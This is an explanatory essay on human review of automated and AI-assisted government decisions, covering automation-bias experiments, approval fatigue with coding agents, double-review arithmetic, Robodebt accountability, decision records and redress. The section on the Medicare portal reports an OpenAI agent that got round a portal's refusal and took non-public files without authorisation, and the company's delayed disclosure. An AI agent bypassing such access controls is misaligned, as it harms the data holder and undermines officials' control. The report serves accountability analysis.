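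Green's main proposal is that agencies should show that a particular form of oversight works before they rely on it. One reply is that some reviewers do catch errors, and a general rule against relying on them would lose that benefit. Another is that a person can take account of something the software has no field for, such as a bereavement or a misunderstanding about the date. Neither reply defeats the proposal, because Green does not call for removing people from decisions.

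More seriously, approval before adoption would have missed the problem with section 42AF(2). When the framework began in 2018, the Act required cancellation if there was no reasonable excuse. Four years later, a change in the law made the software unlawful on this point, although its code had not changed. Agencies would therefore have to repeat Green's review whenever the law or the software changes.

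### Experiments on automation bias

In *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone on a simulated flight task. Crews were just as likely as individuals to miss events that the automation failed to report, and to follow its instructions when other instruments contradicted them.

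Training participants about automation bias made them less likely to follow a wrong instruction, but no less likely to miss events. In a flood, such training might help the incident commander reject an evacuation zone that the software drew around the wrong streets. It would be less likely to help her notice a threatened street that the software never displayed.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found a more complicated pattern in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023 as *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert.

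| Participants | More likely to follow the algorithm than the expert? | More likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype? |
|---|---|---|
| 605 people | No | Not tested |
| 904 people | No | Yes, from either source |
| 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

The civil servants took part shortly after a national scandal in which the Dutch authorities, with the help of a discriminatory algorithm, had wrongly accused many parents of childcare benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. The results are evidence against the idea that officials trust a machine's advice more than a person's, but officials could still be accepting both too readily.

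A 2025 study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, tested human oversight by having about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their review did not reliably remove the discrimination. The participants worked in private-sector fields, though, and a welfare officer who interviews an applicant may notice more than someone reading a profile in an experiment.

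Expert knowledge does not prevent the problem either. In a 2025 randomised trial by Ihsan Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of AI training, diagnosed six written cases with the help of a language model's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the other half. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The trial was small, and the doctors were not treating real patients.

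### Where human review helped

Some of the best evidence for human review comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county's child welfare hotline uses a tool that estimates the risk to a child from administrative records, and for a time the tool displayed some incorrect scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that call workers were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault.

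Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues later studied racial disparities at the same hotline. They reported in 2022 that the tool alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children whose cases went on to an investigation, and that workers' decisions reduced the gap to 9 points. The smaller gap shows that the workers were not simply accepting the score, though it does not prove that each decision was better.

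At the step before the unlawful one in the Australian framework, Services Australia investigated 18,170 alleged failures in the penalty zone between April 2022 and July 2024. After talking to the job seekers, it overturned 27% of the providers' findings, or about 4,900. Illness had prevented many people from complying, and others had confused the time or place.

The call workers and the Services Australia officers both had information that the earlier assessment lacked. The call workers knew what the caller had alleged, and the officers could ask the job seeker what had happened. A reviewer who sees only the software's recommendation and the data behind it is much less likely to find an error.

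Adding a person does not always improve accuracy. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a 2024 article by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Combinations tended to outperform both when the person alone was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

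But accuracy is only one reason to have a person decide. The amended Australian provision required someone to judge whether a penalty was appropriate, and there are no known correct answers to check that judgment against.

### Approving an agent's actions

AI agents add the problem of approval fatigue, in which people check requests less carefully as more arrive. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, asks users for permission before certain actions. The company's 2026 engineering article *Claude Code Auto Mode* reports that users approve 93% of these requests.

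That figure alone does not show that users are careless, because most of the proposed actions may be fine. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, another 2026 Anthropic study, reports that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed.

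These are a supplier's own figures, and they mostly concern programmers who can test the code and undo a bad change. A commander cannot test an evacuation order this way. The figures also weaken Cheng and Cheng's case for letting the software make decisions that people have repeatedly approved, because a record of repeated approvals may reflect a tired approver rather than a reliable agent.

Reviewers may also get worse at catching the software's errors as those errors become rarer. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, people searched cluttered images for particular objects, much as baggage screeners do. They missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If the same happens at an approval gate, an agency that reduces its software's error rate will also have reviewers who catch a smaller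 share of the remaining errors.

The number of requests matters too. If officials had one hour for the 200 approvals in the 50-zone flood and dealt with them one at a time, they would have 18 seconds for each. Grouping related zones would give them more time for each decision, but they would still need to see where the zones differed.

### Why a second reviewer may add little

Requiring a second signature is a common response to doubts about the first. Suppose 1,000 cases contain 20 errors and each reviewer catches half of the errors in the cases she checks. The first reviewer misses 10. If the second checks every approved case independently, she catches half of those and misses 5.

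Now suppose the second reviewer accepts the first reviewer's approval 80% of the time without checking. She checks only 2 of the 10 remaining errors on average and catches 1, so 9 remain. In general, if there are *E* errors, each reviewer catches a share *c* of those she checks, and the second accepts a share *a* of approvals unchecked, the number of errors left is

*E (1 − c) [1 − (1 − a) c]*.

| Share the second reviewer accepts unchecked | Errors she catches | Errors left |
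|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 5 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 80% | 1 | 9 |
| 100% | 0 | 10 |

At 80%, the second reviewer does about a fifth of the checking and catches a fifth as many errors, so the benefit is proportional to her work. The danger is that managers may believe 5 errors remain when there are 9, because the record shows two approvals for every case.

The first reviewer may also relax because she knows someone will check after her. If both reviewers check every case but each catches only 30% of the errors, 9.8 of the 20 remain (20 × 0.7 × 0.7), which is barely better than one careful reviewer would do alone.

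Two careful reviewers may miss the same cases. Suppose that 10 of 20 errors are easy, so that each reviewer catches 90% of them, and 10 are hard, so that each catches only 10%. Each reviewer catches half of the errors overall. Together, they miss an average of 0.1 of the easy errors and 8.1 of the hard ones, or 8.2 in total, instead of the 5 they would miss if all the errors were equally hard to catch.

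An agency can make the second review more useful by hiding the first reviewer's answer until the second has recorded her own. This removes the temptation to copy, but it does not help with hard errors if both reviewers have the same incomplete file. To catch those, the second reviewer needs different evidence. In the flood, one official might check the proposed zone against the river forecast while another asks a crew on the ground which streets are already under water. Services Australia similarly got different evidence by talking with job seekers, which probably helps explain why it did not uphold so many of the providers' findings.

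### Measuring whether anyone is deciding

Agencies cannot tell from an approval log alone whether a reviewer weighed the software's recommendation, as the Information Commissioner's Office expects, or simply applied it. They can look for evidence in how long reviewers take, how often reviewers disagree with the software, whether they catch errors inserted as tests, and whether they are free to refuse.

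#### Time per case

Very short decision times are strong evidence that nobody reviewed a case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report's account of its process, but if the 1.2-second average is right, the doctors could not have read the patients' files.

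Long times show much less than short ones about whether an official read the case, because the software records only how long it was open. Averages can also mislead. If an official approves nine cases in five seconds each and leaves the tenth open for 40 minutes over lunch, her average is about four minutes. An agency should compare each individual time with how long the material takes to read. It should also allow for what the official already knows, since a commander who has studied the riverside district all night may need only a few seconds to review a small change to its boundary.

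#### Override rate

The override rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers reject or change. A rate of zero over thousands of difficult cases is a reason to investigate, but no rate proves that review is working. Suppose again that 1,000 recommendations contain 20 errors. A perfect reviewer rejects only those 20, an override rate of 2%. Someone who rejects 20 cases at random has the same rate but catches only 0.4 errors on average.

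Changes in the rate are also ambiguous. A fall from 10% to 1% may mean that the supplier has improved the software or that the reviewers have given up. To find out which, the agency could have other staff decide a sample of the same cases without seeing the recommendation or the first decision.

Services Australia's 27% would have looked healthy by this measure. It was good evidence that officers really decided whether people had reasonable excuses, but it did not show whether they considered if cancellation was appropriate. Nobody had asked them that question, so they could not override a recommendation on it.

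#### Planted test errors

An agency can insert cases with known errors and count how many its reviewers catch. Airport security does this by projecting images of fictional weapons onto X-ray scans of real bags. Unlike the override rate, this test measures detection directly, but it needs enough cases to be precise. If a reviewer catches 5 of 10 planted errors, her true detection rate could plausibly be from about 19% to 81%. If she catches 50 of 100, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%.

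Planted errors also make errors more common, which may make reviewers more alert. That is useful in daily work, but it means the test may overstate how well reviewers would do without planted errors. The software also has to discard each planted case after the reviewer decides, without revealing beforehand that it is a test. If the case isn't discarded, a planted error that the reviewer misses in an evacuation order could send a false alert to real phones.

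The results cover only the kinds of error someone thought to plant. A tester working from DEWR's business rules would have planted false excuses and mistaken dates, while one working from the amended Act might have invented a job seeker who had no reasonable excuse but attended later the same day. That case would have had a good chance of exposing the missing discretion. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guidance is that testing should start from the legislation and be repeated after every change to the system.

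#### Power to refuse without penalty

An agency can also check whether refusing makes a reviewer's job harder. If approval takes one click and refusal requires a long form, the software encourages approval, whatever the official policy. Targets can have the same effect. An official who must decide 20 cases an hour has three minutes for each, so a refusal that takes 12 minutes to justify uses up the time for three other cases. The agency should find out whether people who refuse more often get worse performance ratings, how often managers reverse their refusals, and whether staff say in confidential interviews that they feel able to refuse.

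Favourable answers would show only that a reviewer could have refused, not that she considered it. But an unfavourable answer can be enough to show that she wasn't deciding, because she had no way to refuse. After April 2022, a Services Australia officer who found no reasonable excuse but thought cancellation pointless appears to have had no way to record that judgement without triggering the cancellation. Anyone who compared the options on the officer's screen with the amended section of the law could have noticed this before the first payment stopped.

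## Who answers for a coordinated action that goes wrong

An officer who had no way to refuse the cancellation of a payment cannot fairly answer for it. The person who lost the payment still needs someone to explain what happened and put it right, but when several agencies took part, each can blame another.

Suppose a bus drives into deep water during the flood evacuation and a passenger breaks her hip. The forecast office had supplied water depths that were an hour old, and the county's software used them to plan the route. The incident commander approved the route, and the transport agency's driver followed it. The forecast office, the county, the commander and the driver may each be able to show that they did what their job normally requires.

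### Four explanations of misplaced blame

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. When many officials contribute to an outcome, it is hard to say which of them is responsible for it. The person at the top may not have known what was happening, and if everyone blames the organisation, no one in particular has to answer. Thompson proposed still judging individuals by asking whether each one's acts or omissions contributed to the outcome and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them. A forecaster who knew the depths were old and sent them without marking them as old would then share responsibility for the injury, whatever anyone else did. But if an accident results from a dozen small, excusable slips, judging each person fairly leaves nobody to blame, and only the organisations can answer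 for how they worked together.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a responsibility gap. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because one of them can predict and control what it does. If the machine keeps learning in use, neither can, so it seems unjust to blame either. One reply is that somebody chose to use an unpredictable machine and can answer for that choice. For example, a county that lets its route software learn from ordinary traffic and never tests it in a flood is responsible for taking that risk. A court can also order compensation without finding that anyone deserves blame. These replies narrow the gap but may not close it, because software can still behave unexpectedly after careful testing.

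In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described almost the opposite problem, the moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human nearest to a failure absorbs the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. One of Elish's cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, whose pilots suddenly had to fly by hand after the autopilot disconnected. Wagner makes a similar point about self-driving cars. Drivers need about 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds for adequate control, so in an emergency their presence may do more to ensure that someone is liable than to prevent the accident.

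The person nearest the failure may still share responsibility, though. If the bus driver saw water across the road and had time to stop, he is partly responsible. An investigator has to establish what he could see and do, and then ask the same about the people who made the earlier choices. In the opinion article *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) uses "oversight fallacy" to mean attaching accountability to visible results when others have already settled the system's objectives and trade-offs. He would have legislators and city leaders set those limits before a system goes into use, although they would not be able to see the water on this particular road.

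In a 2023 paper on algorithmic supply chains, Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh looked at organisations instead of individuals. Several companies may now supply the data, model, hosting and interface of one system. Each knows its immediate suppliers and customers but can see little beyond them, a limit that Cobbe, Veale and Singh call the accountability horizon. The county may know who sold it the route software but not whose model the software relies on. One way buyers can see further is to refuse to buy what they can't inspect and require suppliers to keep logs. That works for a national government but less well for a small county buying from a very large AI company, which is an argument for writing the requirement into law.

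### Whether anyone understood and accepted responsibility

In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a test, the tracing condition, that agencies can apply before anything goes wrong. At least one person involved in designing or using a system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also recognise that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects.

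On the night of the flood, a developer might know that the route software ignores the age of its depth readings, but not that a county uses it for evacuations. The commander accepts responsibility for the evacuation but doesn't know about this weakness. The system fails the test because neither person both knows about the weakness and accepts responsibility. The county could fix this by telling the commander about the weakness or by requiring the developer to approve each new use.

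Passing the test doesn't guarantee good conduct. Someone may understand a system perfectly, accept responsibility for it and still use it unlawfully.

### Naming an institution or a person

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined accountability in 2007 as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a superior. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An institution and a person can each meet these requirements, with different strengths:

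| Requirement | Institution | Named person |
|---|---|---|
| Explain | Has the files, even after the staff have left | Knows what she saw and why she chose as she did |
| Answer questions | Through a representative, who may not have been there | Directly, unless she has a right to stay silent |
| Face consequences | Can pay, apologise and change the system | Can lose her post, pay or reputation |

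The reasons for naming an institution as responsible are mostly practical. The injured passenger needs help with medical costs that a night manager could never pay, and future passengers need the transport agency to change its routes. An institution can also answer for a failure that arose between its staff when no individual did anything very wrong.

An institution's explanation may leave out the choice itself. "The county approved the route" doesn't show whether anyone noticed how old the data was, or whether someone noticed and said nothing. Taxpayers pay for the institution's compensation, so an official who expects to remain anonymous has less reason to be careful. Naming an institution is therefore enough for compensation and repair, but a discretionary choice can't be explained and judged unless someone can identify the person who made it. An agency can publish only the name of the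 office that decided and keep the officer's name in a decision record that courts and investigators can read.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 Australia's federal government demanded repayments from hundreds of thousands of current and former benefit recipients, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The Australian Taxation Office supplied figures on their earnings. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, used those figures to raise debts. The Department of Social Services was responsible for income support policy.

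Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax figures could cover a whole year. The software spread the total evenly across the fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost her job, and claimed benefits in the second half, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging gave her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she appeared to have concealed A$13,000. If she could not explain the discrepancy, she owed a debt, which the government could recover from her later benefits, tax refund or bank account.

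The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the judgment that approved the final compensation, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). The government recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

#### How the legal warning disappeared

A Royal Commission, an independent public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023. According to extracts from its report that Beach reproduces, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned in late 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation. LSJ, a lawyers' journal, reports that the commission found no evidence that the department passed this advice on to Human Services at the time.

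Human Services knew of the objection. In February 2015 it sent ministers a minute mentioning that Social Services thought new legislation would be necessary. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, signed it on 20 February. By 3 March the proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was required and that income would be assessed the same way as before. It did not mention averaging. Social Services had dropped its objection because Human Services appeared to have given up averaging.

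The commission found that Morrison "allowed Cabinet to be misled" because he knew the proposal still involved averaging and did not ask why the warning had gone. It also said that Alan Tudge, the human services minister from 2016, had abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) cast doubt on the legality of the tax office's data exchanges, according to Accountants Daily's *Robodebt report casts doubt on legality of ATO data exchanges*. The commission recommended that the government obtain legal advice on the exchange from end to end. Checking each department's part separately could miss a problem in the transfer.

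#### Who faced consequences

| Forum | Finding | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Royal Commission, 2023 | Failures by ministers and officials | Recommendations, and referrals to other bodies |
| Public service inquiry, 2024 | 97 breaches of the code of conduct by 12 people | Sanctions for four serving staff |
| Anti-corruption commission, March 2026 | Serious corrupt conduct by two of six people | No referral for prosecution |
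| Federal Court, June 2026 | Approval of a settlement, with no trial of the officials' conduct | Government pays up to A$548.5 million |

The public service inquiry concluded that no one person was wholly to blame and described a chain reaction of individual failures, SBS reports. The four people still in the public service received sanctions such as fines, demotions and reprimands. Two former department heads, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, accounted for 25 of the breaches, according to the welfare advocacy body ACOSS. The commissioner could not punish them because they had left. He named them, which he told Information Age was "extremely unusual", but the other ten remain unnamed.

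The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* report found that Mark Withnell intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 while they prepared the Cabinet submission, and that Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme, in 2017. The report explains that the Commission did not seek charges because key admissions made during the investigation are inadmissible in criminal proceedings and the remaining evidence was insufficient. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) reports that the Commission cleared four people of corruption, including Morrison. It takes its title from the reaction of Felicity de Somerville, from whose bank account the government had taken A$11,500 without warning, to the decision not to seek charges.

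Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* notes that the commission held all its hearings in private. The commission published its report, but the people harmed could not watch the officials answer questions. Compelling people to talk may produce a fuller explanation but prevent a prosecution, so one forum may be unable to provide everything Bovens's definition requires.

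The government had already settled a class action in 2021 for about A$112 million. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. These supported a new claim that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The new settlement of A$548.5 million includes a further A$475 million in compensation, and the rest covers legal and administrative costs. About 125,000 people had registered for a share, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026).

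Beach thought that the claim against the individual officials would have been hard to prove, but that making the government liable for what they did would have been "smooth sailing". The officials were its employees, doing their jobs in a programme Cabinet had approved.

Robodebt fits both Thompson's account and his reply to it well. Many people contributed, but investigators with enough power could still establish what some of them had done. Matthias's gap did not arise, because anyone could predict what dividing a sum by 26 would do. The blame did not fall mainly on the most junior staff, although punishment depended heavily on who had stayed in the public service. In its response to the Royal Commission, the Australian Government placed ultimate responsibility on ministers of the former government, its political opponents.

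### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent obtained non-public files from a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, without authorisation from any Australian official. OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model and had given the agent a research task about medical spending. When the portal, which Services Australia runs, refused the agent some information, the agent found a way round the refusal. OpenAI told Information Age, for its article *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, that the information obtained included aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

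Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs most of what followed from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November:

| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox where Services Australia receives security tip-offs from the public |
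| 11 September | Staff find the email |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it |

OpenAI took twelve weeks to tell the agency about the breach, including four weeks after its own staff had documented it. The government then took nine days to inform the prime minister's office, although Services Australia had the email throughout.

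Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to parliament's joint select committee on AI on 6 October. He said the company had waited to understand more of the facts, and had since learned to inform those affected even with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Ministers had at first described the agent's contacts with three other government sites as normal. By the hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, within at least five federal and state sites.

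*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, declined to attend the inquiry. *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (Reuters, 2026) reports that a separate Senate inquiry had also asked him to appear.

OpenAI said that its models took actions it "did not intend", but people at the company chose to give the agent internet access and to run it without safeguards typical of its public models. They can explain those choices even if nobody foresaw this breach, so the case resembles Matthias's gap but doesn't fully fit it. So far OpenAI has answered as an institution, by giving an explanation and taking questions. The consequences are undecided because the government is still considering whether the access broke Australian law. It is also considering compulsory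 reporting of such incidents, which OpenAI and Anthropic both told the committee they would welcome.

### What a decision record should contain

In Robodebt, investigators had to work out years afterward why a warning in one document was missing from a later one. Reviewers of the Eaton Fire had a similar problem with the disputed phone call. A decision record is most useful if the software writes it when the decision is made, before anyone knows something has gone wrong.

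For the bus route, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Shared case number | F-0417, used by every agency in this flood |
| Decision number | County 31, following forecast 12 |
| Power relied on | Written delegation from the county executive, paragraph 2 |
| Information shown | Route map, version 17; water depths measured at 01:50 |
| Alternatives | Hill road, 20 minutes longer; wait for a crew to check the river road |
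| Approver | Incident commander, with name and post |
| Time | Displayed at 02:51:10, approved at 02:51:24 |
| Action approved | Bus 6 to take the river road at 03:00, with the digest of that order |
| Result | Left at 03:04; driver reported deep water at 03:20 |

This entry shows an investigator that the commander had 14 seconds, the depths were an hour old, and a safer road was available. It doesn't settle whether she was at fault, because that depends partly on how clearly the screen displayed the age of the data. The agency should therefore save a copy of the screen as she saw it, as well as the data behind it.

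The record should include the alternatives the approver was offered, because an approval means little without them. If the software offered only the river road, the person who designed that choice has more to answer for than the commander. The record should also include refusals, requests that expired, and actions with no approver at all. If staff must fill in an "approver" field before they can close a case, they will be tempted to enter whoever was on duty.

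Agencies would also benefit from recording who advised the approver and whether the proposal changed afterwards. Australia's audit office found that three departments often consulted ministers' offices when handling freedom of information requests. IDM's *Federal FOI Administration Fails Pro-Disclosure Test* reports that the departments' records could not show whether this advice had changed any decision. In the Robodebt proposal, comparing the February minute with the March version would have immediately exposed the missing legal warning.

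#### Case numbers and clocks

A shared case number lets an investigator collect every agency's entries. The decision numbers show which entry led to which, so she can trace the decisions about the bus from the forecast to the route to the driver. Without these numbers, she would have to match records by time and place, which is slow and, with 50 zones, unreliable.

Clocks cause subtler errors. Suppose the police log a warning that the river road is flooding at 02:50, and the county logs its approval at 02:51. It looks as if the commander ignored the warning. But if the police clock is three minutes slow, the warning came at 02:53, after she had approved. In general, if one clock may be wrong by up to *a* seconds and the other by up to *b*, the order of two events is certain only when their recorded times differ by more than

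*a + b* seconds.

Agencies should synchronise their clocks to a common source and record how far each clock may be off. They should also log when each message arrived, because a warning the police sent at 02:50 may not have reached the county until 02:55.

Time zones need the same care. Some accounts date the Medicare breach to 18 June and others to the early morning of 19 June, probably because it was still the 18th in the United States. Recording every event in Coordinated Universal Time, with local time beside it, avoids this discrepancy.

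### Secrecy, privacy and separate logs

A complete record may contain police intelligence, military rules or advice to ministers, so agencies can't open it to everyone. They can share the case number, the office that decided, the time and the result, and keep the reasons in a restricted part. That restriction also needs limits. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that calling something a Cabinet document should no longer be enough to keep it confidential. The government would need an identifiable public interest reason to withhold all or part of it.

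An independent investigator can read what the public can't, but she still relies on the body she is investigating. Wilson misled the Ombudsman in 2017, and the commission presumably had this kind of conduct in mind when it recommended a legal duty on department heads and staff to assist such investigations.

A complete record can also threaten residents' privacy. A record of everything the commander saw may contain the names and disabilities of every resident on the bus, and copying it to four agencies increases the risk of a leak. One solution is for each agency to keep its own data and put only a digest in the shared record. An investigator can later obtain the original and check it against the digest to confirm that nobody has changed it. For short or predictable data, such as "wheelchair: yes", the agency must combine the entry with a secret random value before computing the digest. Otherwise,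 anyone could try both answers and see which one matches.

This works only as long as the original exists. If the transport agency deletes its logs after 30 days and the passenger complains after 60, the digest proves that a file existed but not what it contained. The agencies need a common minimum retention period and a rule that any complaint or serious injury suspends deletion at every agency.

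When different bodies hold the logs, each can also check the others' accounts. After OpenAI's email, Services Australia searched its own logs to see whether the agent had done more than the company reported. The agency had apparently not noticed the breach before then, even though it held the logs. OpenAI has said it is spending more than US$500,000 a day using AI models to review about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. Few public agencies could afford a search on that scale, so contracts and legislation should specify who has to search, how soon, and whom they must tell.

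### Redress for the person harmed

The injured passenger does not know whether her accident began with the forecast, the software or the driver, and finding out could cost more than her claim is worth. Three arrangements would spare her some of the investigation.

Under joint liability, a person harmed by the action can claim her whole loss from any of the bodies legally responsible for it, and the bodies then divide the cost among themselves. Suppose her loss is $10,000 and a court holds the county 50% responsible, the transport agency 30% and the software supplier 20%, but the supplier is bankrupt. If each pays only its own share, she receives $8,000. Under joint liability, she can recover the full $10,000 from the county, and the two public bodies bear the supplier's $2,000. The GDPR has a similar rule for organisations responsible for damage from the same processing of personal data.

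Robodebt's claimants had a similar advantage for a simpler reason. Both departments belonged to the Commonwealth of Australia, so the claimants could sue the Commonwealth without proving how much harm each department had caused. A county, a charity and a private company have no common owner. Even with joint liability, a claimant still has to prove that somebody was liable, many emergency laws protect public bodies from claims over discretionary decisions, and money may arrive very late. Some of the robodebt debts date from 2015, but Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says that fixed payments of A$1,750 or A$1,000 each should be made by March 2027, and that payments after individual assessment should begin in mid-2028.

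A lead agency gives a person harmed by the action one body to deal with from the start. It can collect the records, explain what happened and arrange urgent help. But it may not control what went wrong. If a county leads, it can't correct a forecast office's data or discipline a bus driver, and its staff may prefer an explanation that blames somebody else. A country that refuses an ETIAS application only because another country objected has the same problem in court.

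A single point of appeal, such as a tribunal or ombudsman with jurisdiction over every body involved, is more independent. It helps a person harmed by the action only if it can obtain all the records, suspend the action while it considers the case, and order each body to correct its part. Otherwise the person may win a ruling against a county while a transport agency keeps the wrong information about them.

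| From the passenger's position | Joint liability | Lead agency | Single point of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where she goes | Any liable body, usually through a court | The lead agency | The tribunal or ombudsman |
| What she gets soonest | Often nothing until a settlement or judgment | An explanation and practical help | A temporary halt, if the law allows one |
| What she may not get | A corrected decision | An independent view | Compensation, unless the body can order it |

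Robodebt also shows that a successful appeal may help only the person who brought it. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which then reviewed such decisions, rejected income averaging many times, but the government continued the scheme. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme therefore recommended that the departments identify significant rulings and bring them to senior officials, and that the tribunal's successor publish important first-instance decisions. When software applies one rule to thousands of people, an appeal body should also be able to require the agency to find every similar case.

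People who don't know that software was involved in a decision may never appeal it. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that Australia's information commissioner reviewed 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions, and only four disclosed doing so. The government has promised a general legal framework for automated decisions. Public consultation ended in January 2025, but the government had given no date for a draft by November 2026, according to Tin Tức's Vietnamese-language report *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026). In September, Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill that would require agencies to tell people about an automated decision, explain its basis and guarantee a right to review.

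The passenger is best off with all three arrangements, because the lead agency can help her the next morning, the appeal body can correct the records and examine the route software, and joint liability can make sure somebody pays. The loan applicant in the SCHUFA case got stuck between organisations. To keep that from happening to her, her notice should give the shared case number and the appeal body's address, and any agency she contacts by mistake should have to forward her complaint.
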